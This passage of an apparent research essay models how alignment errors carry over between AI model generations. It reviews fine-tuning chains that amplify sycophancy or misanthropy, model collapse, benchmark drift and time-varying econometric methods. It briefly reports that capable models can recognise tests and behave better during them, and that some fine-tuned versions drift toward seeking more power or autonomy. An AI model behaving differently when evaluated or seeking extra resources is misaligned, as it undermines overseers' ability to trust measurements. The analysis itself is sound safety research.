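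This equation's final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy at every level of hint accuracy, on both sides of the jump between 25% and 50%. In a second experiment, on 15 internal features of another model, the correlation between estimated and measured changes at each step was 0.98.

Those results are less useful for forecasting than they appear, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after a training step. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as accounting. To forecast a whole training run, they would need what physicists call a closure, an additional assumption about how the quantities in the equation change over time. The value-dynamics project used perhaps the simplest closure, that spread and agreement keep their first-round values, and its main errors arose because those values changed.

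Other researchers have looked for measurements, taken before training, that predict its effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effects on a wider set of 66. Similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The correlation reached 0.45 when they instead compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, as it applied the values to examples. The highest possible correlation for a similarity measure of this kind was about 0.89.

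*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) used the training data and the model as it was before training to predict which values would change. On a dataset of buggy code, comparing the meanings of texts failed to predict the changes, while activations predicted them moderately well. A 1% sample of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole. Keeping only the main directions in which the values' representations differed sometimes gave slightly better predictions than the full representations, as expected if a few quantities matter most. But the researchers called their overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspected that their approximations were too simple. Many values also rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so some of the successful predictions may reflect that one tendency.

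Both studies predicted which values would change more than others. A succession map also needs the size of the change and the share of the predecessor's error that carries over, and a rank correlation gives neither. Only the value-dynamics rule predicts an actual level, but not until someone has run the first round and measured the spread and agreement. To forecast a recipe nobody has run yet, a developer would have to predict those two quantities from the recipe's features, and so again faces the problem of having more features than generations.

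## Whether changing the recipe changes the map in practice

Drifting, switching and recipe-based maps all have extra coefficients, which are worth estimating only if changing the recipe changes the map. The clearest evidence comes from controlled chains, in which researchers train each model on its predecessor's outputs, or starting from its weights, under a known recipe. If two chains start from the same model and their recipes differ in one ingredient, any difference between the chains comes from that ingredient or from chance.

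### Chains of fine-tuned models

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, built such chains for seven traits. Four are undesirable: misalignment (reckless financial advice), sycophancy, misanthropy and hopelessness. The other three are superstitious optimism (labelled "lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone (labelled "bliss"), and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares.

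Each chain began with an original model from the Qwen3 or Llama 3 family. The researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of seed examples that displayed the trait. The resulting seed model generated training data for its successor, which generated data for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers to 12 questions on a scale of 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. A chain counted as amplifying if any generation from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model.

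They compared three training methods, one of them in two versions:

| Method | What each cycle trains on | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The predecessor's answers to requests for advice | Original model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |
| Document fine-tuning | Free-form documents by the predecessor | Original model | 12 amplifications in 270 trials |
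| Continual preference training | Pairs that favour the predecessor's answers over the original model's | Predecessor | Traits reliably amplified |
| Restarted preference training | The same kind of pairs | Original model | Traits mostly did not amplify |

Direct preference optimisation, the preference method, makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. In the continual version, scores for "lucky" and "bliss" rose strongly, and some chains reached the top of the scale. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment only slightly. In the restarted version, amplification occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

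The contrast between continual and restarted preference training is the best evidence here that a recipe can change a map, because the two versions differ mainly in their starting weights. But Roe and colleagues found no amplification in a further test of document fine-tuning, where each cycle continued from its predecessor's weights. Amplification therefore seems to require both preference training and inherited weights.

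Roe and colleagues suggest that the recipes have different effects because supervised and document fine-tuning make a fresh model imitate the last one, and the copy loses something each time. Continual preference training, in their account, pushes a model further from the original at every cycle. In a succession map, each push could be a positive intercept with a slope near 1, which is also how a judge moved a model's values in the value-dynamics project. A slope above 1 would also make the scores climb, so the rise alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

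Level scores are just as ambiguous. If a trait persists unchanged, the map could have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, or it could have any slope if the seed model started at the fixed point.

The 15-point criterion measures how far a trait rises, not the slope of the map. Two invented maps show the difference, each starting from a seed model that scores 20. With a slope of 1.05 and no intercept, the trait compounds, but the chain counts as stable because the sixth generation scores only 27. With a slope of 0.5 and a fixed point of 40, differences shrink, but the chain counts as amplifying because the fourth generation scores almost 39. Long chains are more informative, since a slope of 1.05 would raise a score of 20 to 53 after 20 cycles. Roe and colleagues ran some supervised chains for that long and found that "bliss" could persist without growing.

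### How much of the difference is chance

Small changes in the set-up sometimes had large effects. In supervised fine-tuning, the "lucky" trait amplified with 24 seed examples when each cycle used 30 or 40 new examples. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle.

The seed examples affect only the seed model. The later cycles used the same recipe in both cases, so the chains should have followed the same map from slightly different starting points, even though the result looks like a change of map. A straight-line map with a moderate slope could not send one chain up and the other almost to zero, so either the map is sharply curved or chance made the difference.

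Replications suggest chance as the explanation. Roe and colleagues repeated several amplifying chains with the same seed model and settings, changing only the random seeds used for later sampling and training. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats. The rate varied by trait, from none of 20 for "lucky" to 20 of 30 for hopelessness. Some decline was likely, since the researchers had chosen chains that had amplified before.

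Only 1 of 170 repeats amplified when the seed model was also retrained. Much of that drop probably occurred because many retrained seed models barely had the trait to begin with. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could move a seed model from a 5% threshold for showing the trait to a 40% threshold.

Process noise can therefore be large enough to look like a change of recipe. An outsider with one chain from each of two recipes could easily mistake an unlucky run for a new regime. The contrast in preference training is more convincing because amplification appeared across a wide range of settings, and also when the rejected answers came from a more recent model instead of the original.

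High scores also don't always mean that a model has become more dangerous. The "lucky" chains that amplified under supervised fine-tuning ended in strings of emojis, which GPT-4o-mini scored close to the maximum. Amplified sycophancy was more worrying, because those models stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. Under continual preference training, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter.

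All these chains were small compared with commercial training, with small datasets and single-turn prompts. The supervised and document experiments also relied on LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that using LoRA can determine whether a trait passes to a student at all. The results show that a recipe can change a map, but the slopes may not be the same for a developer who builds each generation from scratch.

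### Replacing data and accumulating it

Research on model collapse describes more exactly how data recipes affect inheritance. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality when models train on earlier models' outputs. The error is a failure to match real data, not misalignment, but it passes from one generation to the next in a similar way.

Much early work assumed that each model's output replaced all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the output to the old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model generate a new dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh model on either the new dataset alone or all the data so far. Test error rose over the generations when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

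Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested replacement datasets that grew at the same rate. Models trained on those datasets still got worse, but more slowly. Accumulation worked less well in models that generated pictures of faces, where it slowed the rise in error without stopping it.

They also proved a version of the result for a sequence of linear models. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of expected error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, generation $i$ adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first amount. When replacement datasets grow, the amounts shrink only as $1/i$, and their sum still grows without limit, though very slowly.

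A follow-up paper, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026), gives the slope for a model that estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution from a growing pool of data. Each generation adds $n$ points to the $N$ already there. A share $\alpha$ of the new points comes from the latest model and the rest are real, but nobody can tell which are which.

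Suppose the latest estimate of the mean is wrong by $\delta$. The average of the old pool is then wrong by $\delta$ as well, while the new points are wrong by $\alpha\delta$ on average. The next estimate is the average of the whole pool, so its expected error is

$$\frac{N + \alpha n}{N + n}\;\delta$$

The fraction is the slope of a succession map. In their simulations, the pool starts with 20 real points and each generation adds 10. If half of the new points are synthetic, the slope is 25/30 = 0.83 at the first transition and 115/120 = 0.96 at the tenth. The slope drifts towards 1 even though the recipe stays the same, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

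The error shrinks to zero when the product of these slopes goes to zero, the same condition that applies to any line of models with changing slopes. Turgeman and Tirer proved that this happens with any fixed share of real data above zero, but it can take a very long time. With 90% synthetic data, halving the expected squared error requires 32 times as many points.

If all the new data are synthetic, the slope is exactly 1 whether developers replace the old data or keep them. The recipes differ in process noise, which a comparison of slopes alone would miss. Under accumulation, each batch's random error has less weight as the pool grows, and in the simulated example its variance falls about sixteenfold between the first transition and the tenth. Under replacement, the new batch is the entire dataset, so its random error always counts in full.

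These results have limits. Barzilai and Shamir proved in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) that some models collapse badly even when data accumulate. When Turgeman and Tirer trained an image generator on mixed data with a high synthetic share, its quality eventually stopped improving, which their theory does not predict. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" should mean, reports that test error seems to stabilise if developers train on only a sample of the accumulated data, but that no one had proved it must.

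### What released models show

Released families offer no such control. Outsiders can only give successive versions the same test and see how the scores change.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The models had between 6 and 12 billion parameters and were tested on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether they recognise toxic statements, and XSTest tests whether they know which requests to refuse.

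Scores changed by 8.0 percentage points on average from one generation to the next. In a simulation where only random sampling varied, the average change was 2.2 points. The simulation treats test results as independent, which could make that figure too high or too low, but the gap between the two averages is large. Later models also did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons (47.5%).

Relying on an old safety score for a new release is therefore unwise. But the size of the changes is weak evidence of whether the map changed. A constant map can also produce large changes if a family starts far from its fixed point, as when the error fell from 20 to 14 in the first example of a succession map.

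The direction of change is a little more informative. Without noise, a constant map with a positive slope keeps moving a family in the same direction. In the audit, 11 of the 20 short histories, one for each family on each benchmark, reversed direction.

We can go further and fit a constant map exactly. If $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are a family's three scores, then subtracting the equation for the first transition from the equation for the second removes the intercept and leaves

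$$b = \frac{G_3 - G_2}{G_2 - G_1}$$

The slope is the same whether we use scores or errors, because an error is just 100 minus the score. The results for four of the histories, which are calculations from the published scores and not estimates by Fan and colleagues, vary enormously:

| Family and benchmark | Three scores (%) | Slope | Implied fourth score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BBQ | 49.7, 56.2, 61.3 | 0.78 | 65 |
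| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 42.5, 51.3, 24.7 | −3.0 | 105 |
| Yi, TruthfulQA | 41.8, 39.8, 50.8 | −5.5 | −10 |
| Gemma, BBQ | 31.7, 30.3, 65.0 | −24.8 | −795 |

Three of the four maps predict an impossible score for the next generation. Only Mistral's history on BBQ looks like a steady approach to a fixed point, which would be a score of about 80.

Even that slope is sensitive to small changes in the middle score. It would be 0.36 if the middle score were 2 points higher and 1.58 if it were 2 points lower, and at 1.58 differences between models would grow instead of shrinking. Gemma's slope is so extreme because the formula divides by the first change, which was only −1.4 points, less than sampling alone would typically produce. Raising Gemma's middle score by 2.8 points would change its slope from −24.8 to +22.8.

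These numbers do not prove that the maps changed, because a line fits two transitions exactly and leaves no data to test whether it stayed the same. But a constant, noise-free contraction with a positive slope is unlikely to explain the histories as a whole, since it requires a slope between 0 and 1 and only 7 of the 20 histories give one. The other 13 require noise, a map that changed between transitions, or a slope outside that range, and three scores are too few to determine which.

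Chance alone would give a similar spread of slopes. If every generation's score were an independent draw from one normal distribution, with no inheritance, two-thirds of the slopes would be negative and half would lie between −1 and 1. In the audit, 11 of the 20 slopes are negative and 11 lie between −1 and 1. The comparison is rough because the histories share models and benchmarks, but it gives no reason to treat any single slope as a measure of inheritance.

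Comparing families with each other makes better use of the data. For each benchmark, we can check whether the families that started ahead also finished ahead, then combine the five benchmarks into one slope per transition. The slope is about 0.45 between the first and second generations and about −0.25 between the second and third, each with a standard error of about 0.25. The difference is just under two standard errors, which might suggest that the map changed, but almost all of it comes from BBQ. Without BBQ, the slopes are 0.23 and 0.08.

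The known differences between releases don't explain much either. Mistral's three models all have 7 billion parameters, and their scores moved by only 3.7 points on average. Qwen's models are the same size, but their scores moved by 11.3 points, more than in the two families whose models grew. The largest average change between releases was from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, which kept the same size and tokeniser (the component that splits text into units). That change presumably came from the data or post-training, which the audit could not isolate.

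### Families that move in different directions

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) also found mixed trends, in commercial models. The study tested four models and their successors on the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, and human annotators rated the answers for harm. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, rose in two model families and fell in the other two.

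It is tempting to conclude that the families have different maps. However, a single contraction would also make low rates rise and high rates fall, because it draws every family towards the same fixed point. A least-squares line through the four pairs has a slope of 0.65 and a fixed point of about 37%, and it fits surprisingly well:

| Older and newer model | Older rate (%) | Newer rate (%) | Rate on the shared line (%) |
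|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19 | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39 | 34 | 38 |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62 | 55 | 53 |

The shared line is not a result from the paper, and there is good reason to doubt that it measures inheritance. Some developers may consistently put more effort into safety than others, which would keep their models near the bottom of the ranking in both generations. The slope would then look like inheritance, as it does when a change of intercept is hidden in a pooled fit. With one transition per family, we can't separate inheritance from the effect of consistent developer effort.

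The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright than their predecessors. A model that refuses almost everything produces few harmful answers, so a decision to reduce refusals could by itself explain the rise in harmful answers in those families. The annotator group also changed, from 17 people to 12, and a stricter group would have raised every newer model's rate of harmful answers.

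Other tests of frontier models show more consistent progress. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool in which one AI model audits another, reported meaningful improvement over earlier generations on most measures of alignment. The tool ran each model twice through 181 scenarios. These differ from the adversarial prompts used by Ford and colleagues, so both findings could be right. A developer can reduce a model's deception in ordinary use while making it easier to trick, and a single value for alignment error would not show both changes.

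### When a recipe changes the measurement

So far, we have treated a change in score as a change in how a model tends to behave, but a new recipe can also change how well the test detects that behaviour. For example, the audit by Fan and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, and one of its three prompt formats asked for some reasoning before the final choice. A newer model that reasoned at greater length might reach the limit before giving its final choice and lose points without being any less truthful.

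Reasoning can have a much larger effect than this. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful advice in the training data varied between versions. The main test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured whether the model would decline offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task required.

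Kaplan first measured the test's noise by asking every model each question twice. The two sets of answers differed by 0.6 points on average. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, where answers varied more.

The next table shows the fall in aligned answers compared with a version that Kaplan trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far the model's internal activations moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement in the fully harmful version.

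| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on (points) | Fall with reasoning off (points) | Internal movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

Each row describes one set of weights. At 75%, the model seemed unaffected when it reasoned first but was 30 points less aligned when it did not. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

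Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies in the versions Kaplan checked, so misaligned reasoning did not seem to lie behind the harmless answers. In a separate run at the 75% level, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from 23 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence reduced it to about 15 points, although that result is less certain.

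Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the model's original safety training. Or it may push every version close to the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. This third explanation can't be sufficient on its own, because a fall of 30 points is too large for a ceiling effect to hide.

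A succession map could mislead if a developer changes the reasoning setting between generations. If the version with 50% harmful data were the predecessor, tested with reasoning off, and the version with 75% were its successor, tested with reasoning on, the share of misaligned answers would fall from about 27% to about 5%, which would look like a large improvement. With reasoning off for both, the share would rise from 27% to 43%.

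A consistent setting does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose the versions with 50%, 75% and 90% harmful data were three successive generations. With reasoning off, the two changes are 15.4 and 5.7 points, which gives a slope of 0.37. With reasoning on, they are 0.3 and 7.5 points, which gives a slope of 25. That is about as extreme as Gemma's slope on BBQ, and it comes from the same weights that give a perfectly ordinary slope when the model answers directly. (Kaplan trained these versions separately from one starting model, so neither number measures real inheritance.)

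Part of the contrast is noise, since the test cannot detect a change of 0.3 points, but part is systematic. The test with reasoning on hardly responds to moderate drift and then responds sharply to larger drift, so a straight-line map would look curved or broken if measured with it. An analyst might report a structural break at the 90% version even though the internal readings had moved steadily.

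Testers can reduce this risk by measuring every generation with reasoning both on and off. Anthropic turned reasoning off for its own and OpenAI's models in the *Petri 2.0* comparison, so such reasoning probably does not explain the improvement it found in them. It also warned that many capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. If newer models are better at recognising tests, their scores could improve faster than their behaviour in ordinary use.

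Changing the recipe may change both the map and which score of a predecessor's alignment error better predicts the next generation. A successor that starts from its predecessor's weights would inherit any drift in them, including drift that doesn't show when the predecessor reasons before answering. A successor trained only on answers its predecessor gave after reasoning might inherit much less.

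## Whether a few generations can identify a changing map

A new recipe can change the map, so we want to recover the changes from the alignment errors of successive models. This is hard because model families are short, but even unlimited data would not identify a map that can change freely at every step.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Take the easiest case, with exact tests and no process noise. A family of $G$ generations then gives $G - 1$ equations of the form

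$$x_{t+1} = a_t + b_t\,x_t$$

If every transition has its own slope and intercept, there are $2(G-1)$ unknowns. For any choice of slopes, setting each intercept to $a_t = x_{t+1} - b_t\,x_t$ satisfies every equation exactly. The data therefore cannot rule out any sequence of slopes, whether it shrinks inherited error or amplifies it. Each additional generation adds one equation and two unknowns, so the shortage of equations grows.

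If we assume that all the recipes share one slope, the $G - 1$ intercepts and the slope make $G$ unknowns, still one more than the $G - 1$ equations. The same formula gives matching intercepts for any slope we choose.

The next table counts the unknowns in each model. The last column gives the smallest family with at least as many transitions as unknowns.

| Model | Unknowns | Number for six models (five transitions) | Generations needed |
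|---|---|---|---|
| Constant map | Slope, intercept, noise variance | 3 | 4 |
| Random-walk drift | Starting slope and intercept, two drift variances, noise variance | 5 | 6 |
| One break | Two slopes, two intercepts, date, noise variance | 6 | 7 |
| Two recurring regimes | Two slopes, two intercepts, two noise variances, two switching probabilities | 8 | 9 |
| Shared slope, free intercepts | One slope, $G - 1$ intercepts | 6 | No number is enough |
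| Separate map for each transition | $G - 1$ slopes, $G - 1$ intercepts | 10 | No number is enough |

The drifting map is harder to estimate than its five unknowns suggest, because they describe how ten coefficients move, and the random-walk assumption fills in whatever the data leave open. Having as many observations as unknowns is also a bare minimum. By Pesaran and Timmermann's rule of two to three observations per unknown, even the constant map needs seven to ten generations once we count its noise variance.

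### Rival maps for the same series

The series 20, 14, 11, 9.5 came from a constant map with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 4. A map with no intercept fits it just as well if the slope rises at each transition, from 14/20 = 0.70 to 11/14 = 0.79 to 9.5/11 = 0.86. So each recipe could be passing on half the error it inherits and adding some of its own, or adding none and passing on a larger share each time.

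To forecast with the second map, we have to assume something about its next slope. Suppose the slope keeps rising by 0.078 per generation, as it did between the last two transitions:

| Generation | Constant map | Rising slope, no intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.75 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 19.6 |

The forecasts for the fifth generation differ by only 0.2 points, less than the noise in almost any real test. By the tenth generation, one forecast has settled at 8 and the other has returned nearly to the first model's level.

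The fifth and sixth generations would not necessarily settle the matter either. If we divide the constant map by $x_t$, we get

$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{x_t} = 0.5 + \frac{4}{x_t}$$

This ratio rises towards 1 as the error falls towards 8. If a map has no intercept and its slope follows the same path, it will agree with the constant map forever. The two forecasts diverge only because we assumed the slope would keep rising past 1.

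Now suppose the developers used a new recipe for the last transition only. We know only that its map turned an error of 11 into 9.5, so any intercept $a$ and slope $b$ with $a + 11b = 9.5$ will fit. The table shows four possibilities. Its last column gives the benefit to the next generation if developers first remove 5 points of error from the current model.

| Slope | Intercept | Next error if the recipe is reused | Eventual error | Benefit of a 5-point repair |
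|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8.75 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 0.86 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | −3.7 | 7.7 | 0 | 6 |

The forecasts for the next model lie within 2 points of each other, but the maps differ widely in how much repairing the current model would help later ones. With a slope of 0, the repair does nothing for the successor, while with a slope of 1.2, the benefit grows with each generation. The map with slope 1.2 gives the lowest forecast but is also the most dangerous, because a family that started with an error above 18.5 would get steadily worse.

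### What more generations would fix

Some of the problems with short histories shrink as the number of transitions grows. The small-sample bias in the slope is about ten times smaller at fifty transitions than at five. Estimates of the noise variance become more precise, and we are less likely to estimate zero drift when the map is drifting. If regimes are long, each one eventually contains enough transitions to fit a separate line to it.

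These improvements depend on the map staying the same for a while, or at least changing in some regular way. Without such a restriction, we can't separate changes in the map from noise at any length. Suppose the slope is constant, and each recipe moves the intercept away from its average $a$ by a random amount $u_t$ that is unrelated to earlier changes:

$$x_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + u_t + \text{process noise}$$

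The data depend only on the sum of the last two terms. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the sum has a standard deviation of 5. A family in which every recipe has the same intercept, and the process noise has a standard deviation of 5, would produce exactly the same distribution of histories as this one, in which the recipes differ.

Random changes in the slope leave more of a trace, because their effect grows with the predecessor's error. If the slope varies with standard deviation $s$ and the process noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the successor's error has variance

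$$\sigma^2 + s^2 x_t^2$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $s = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 2.06 for a predecessor with an error of 5 and 2.83 for one with an error of 20. But the same pattern could arise if the slope is constant and badly misaligned predecessors have less predictable successors. With normal distributions, a constant map whose noise has this variance produces the same distribution of data.

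A restriction on how the coefficients move can help distinguish a change in the map from an unlucky training run. For example, a lasting change in the intercept raises the error of every later generation, while the effect of one unlucky run fades at the rate set by the slope. *A quasi-Bayesian local likelihood approach to time varying parameter VAR models* (Petrova, 2018) gives two conditions on the coefficients, either of which makes it possible to estimate their path reliably from a long enough history. Under the first, the coefficients follow a fixed curve, perhaps with a few jumps, that stretches over the whole history, so doubling the number of observations shows the same curve in finer detail. Under the second, the coefficients can move at random, but the typical step between neighbouring observations must shrink as the history gets longer, roughly in inverse proportion to the square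 root of its length.

AI development seems unlikely to meet either condition. Each generation usually brings a new recipe, which extends the curve instead of adding points between the old ones. More generations would help only if developers changed their recipes less each time.

Smoothness is also the wrong assumption if a recipe changes abruptly. *A Tutorial on Estimating Time-Varying Vector Autoregressive Models* (Haslbeck, Bringmann and Waldorp, 2017), a guide for psychologists who track people's moods, describes a method that builds each changing coefficient from a set of simple curves. According to the tutorial, a sudden jump would make the estimates wrong nearby, though still good for the constant stretches on either side. A family of six models has only five transitions, so all of them are near the jump. The method also usually needs at least three curves per coefficient, so fitting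 a slope and an intercept would mean estimating six weights from five transitions.

### Drift mistaken for changing noise

So far the noise has followed one fixed rule. If its size can also change over time, a period of large random shocks can look like a period of strong inheritance. For a constant map with a slope between −1 and 1, the long-run variance of alignment error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-b^2}$$

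Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the variance then quadruples. The standard deviation of the noise may have doubled, or the slope may have risen to 0.90. Three generations after an unusually bad one, 13% of its excess error remains if the noise doubled, and 73% remains if the slope rose.

Economists have argued over the same ambiguity in US inflation, which was low and stable in the early 1960s, high and volatile in the 1970s, and low again after the early 1980s. Some blame bad monetary policy, which would have changed the coefficients that link inflation to its own past and to other variables. Others blame bad luck, meaning larger shocks.

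Cogley and Sargent (2002), in *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, fitted a model with drifting coefficients and a constant noise variance. They found that inflation became much more persistent in the 1970s and then less so. Stock, in *Comment*, objected that the model forced every change in volatility to show up as a change in the coefficients. His own estimates of persistence stayed close to a slope of 1. When he re-estimated it in successive 12-year windows, the 90% confidence intervals included 1 with one brief exception. However, each window had only 48 quarterly observations, so the intervals were wide and a real change could have gone undetected.

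Christopher Sims raised the same objection and another, which Cogley and Sargent (2003) describe in *Drifts and Volatilities*. He pointed out that the original paper reported filtered estimates, which change as new observations arrive even if the true coefficients never do.

In their reply, Cogley and Sargent used smoothed estimates instead and let both the coefficients and the noise variances drift. The noise had changed a great deal. Shocks to inflation and interest rates jumped between 1979 and 1981, and the standard deviation of shocks to unemployment had fallen by about 60% since the late 1950s. But the coefficients still drifted. Inflation had almost no persistence in the early 1960s, while in the 1970s it was roughly as persistent as a series with a slope between 0.85 and 0.97.

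They also explained why earlier tests had found no change in the coefficients. They simulated 10,000 histories from their own model, in which the coefficients do drift, and applied a standard test for a break at an unknown date. It detected a change in only 11% to 25% of the histories, depending on which equations they tested. A test designed for random-walk drift did no better. One version of the break test did better, detecting drift in the inflation equation 71% of the time, and it rejected constant coefficients at the 1% level in the actual data. The other tests' failure to find drift is therefore weak evidence against drift.

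Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, modelled regimes instead of drift and reached a different conclusion. They compared models in which the coefficients, the noise variances or both could switch, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. In the best-fitting model, only the variances switched. In the best model with changing coefficients, only the central bank's policy rule changed, and those changes were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation. When they simulated history with the same shocks but the policy rule of the later, calmer years, inflation followed almost the same path. They warned that tests which do not properly allow for changing variances are strongly biased towards finding changes in the coefficients.

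Later work has not settled the question. Petrova found that both persistence and volatility fell after the 1970s. QuantEcon's online lecture *Drifts and Volatilities* refitted Cogley and Sargent's model to the original data and again found drift in both the coefficients and the noise, but some of its conclusions were less certain. It estimated a 74% probability that the central bank responded more strongly to inflation in 1985 than in 1975, compared with Cogley and Sargent's 92%.

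Part of the difficulty is that changes in noise are easier to detect than changes in coefficients. Suppose we follow a jittery quantity with a slight upward trend for ten years. Weekly readings measure the jitter much better than yearly ones do, but they barely improve the estimate of the trend, which depends on where the quantity started and ended. As QuantEcon explains, the same asymmetry applies to the economic data, so evidence of changing noise will tend to be stronger than evidence of changing coefficients, even when both have changed.

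The drifting maps described earlier for AI held the process noise constant, as Cogley and Sargent did at first. If a developer moves to a less predictable training method, the estimated inheritance may rise even though only the noise has changed. Letting the noise drift too would in principle remove this bias, but the economists who did this with four decades of quarterly or monthly data still disagreed.

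### When developers respond to the last model

Developers choose recipes partly in response to how earlier models behaved. If a model turns out to be deceptive, for example, they will probably put more effort into honesty training for the next one. The recipe then depends on the predecessor's error, so we can't easily tell whether the recipe or the predecessor's error caused the successor's error.

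Suppose developers put $s_t$ units of effort into safety training for the next generation, and each unit removes $k$ points of error:

$$x_{t+1} = 4 + b\,x_t - k\,s_t$$

If the safety training effort $s_t$ always equals the last model's error $x_t$, the effective slope is $b - k$. The series 20, 14, 11, 9.5 fits whenever $b - k = 0.5$. The slope $b$ could be 0.5 with useless safety training ($k = 0$), 0.9 with training that removes 0.4 points per unit of effort ($k = 0.4$), or 1.1 with training that removes 0.6 ($k = 0.6$).

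The differences would appear if the developers stopped the training. If the current generation had an error of 9.5, the next would have an error of 8.75 in the first case, 12.55 in the second and 14.45 in the third. Error would eventually settle at 8 in the first case and 40 in the second. In the third, it would keep growing until it neared the top of the scale.

In the earlier example, repairs before release hid a dangerous slope in a similar way. Here, though, even a complete record of the recipes would not help. Effort always equals the predecessor's error, so a regression can't separate their effects, no matter how many generations follow the same rule. We would need variation in effort that did not come from the predecessor's error.

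False beliefs can survive for the same reason. If the training is useless but the developers think it removes 0.4 points per unit, every new model will match their forecast, and they will continue the training. Cogley and Sargent describe a government that repeatedly estimates a model of the economy, uses it to set policy, and then updates it. This process can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the policy keeps producing data that support the government's beliefs.

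Developers may also change recipes only after a bad result, which makes new recipes look better than they are. Suppose the map is constant, with a slope of 0.5 and a fixed point of 8, and an unlucky training run produces a model with an error of 16. The developers switch to a new recipe with the same map. Its first model will have an error of about 12, and they may credit the new recipe with an improvement of 4 points that the old one would also have produced.

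Changes in the noise, which complicated the inflation debate, can sometimes help identify the map. Take two quantities that affect each other within the same period, such as safety effort and the error it responds to. Four numbers describe how the two quantities respond to two independent kinds of shock, but their variances and covariance supply only three measurements. If the sizes of the shocks then change while the responses stay the same, the second period adds three measurements and only two unknowns, the new sizes. That makes six measurements and six unknowns. *Time-Varying Identification of Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Camehl and Woźniak, 2025) uses a more elaborate version of this idea to study US monetary policy.

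They had almost 65 years of monthly data. With six AI models, we could hardly estimate one set of variances, let alone two. The method also requires the responses to stay constant while the noise changes, but a new recipe may change both.

### How far assumptions can narrow the range

An optimist can accept the counting argument and reply that few people consider every sequence of slopes plausible. If recipes change gradually, we can assume a limit on how far the slope and intercept move in each generation and work out which values remain possible.

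We can calculate the range of the latest slope exactly for the series 20, 14, 11, 9.5. In the table, "noise" is the most that chance could have raised or lowered each successor's error. The tests are still exact.

| Largest change in slope | Largest change in intercept | Noise | Possible values of the latest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 point | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | None | 0.20 to 0.80 |
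| 0.1 | 1 | None | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 point | −0.06 to 1.06 |

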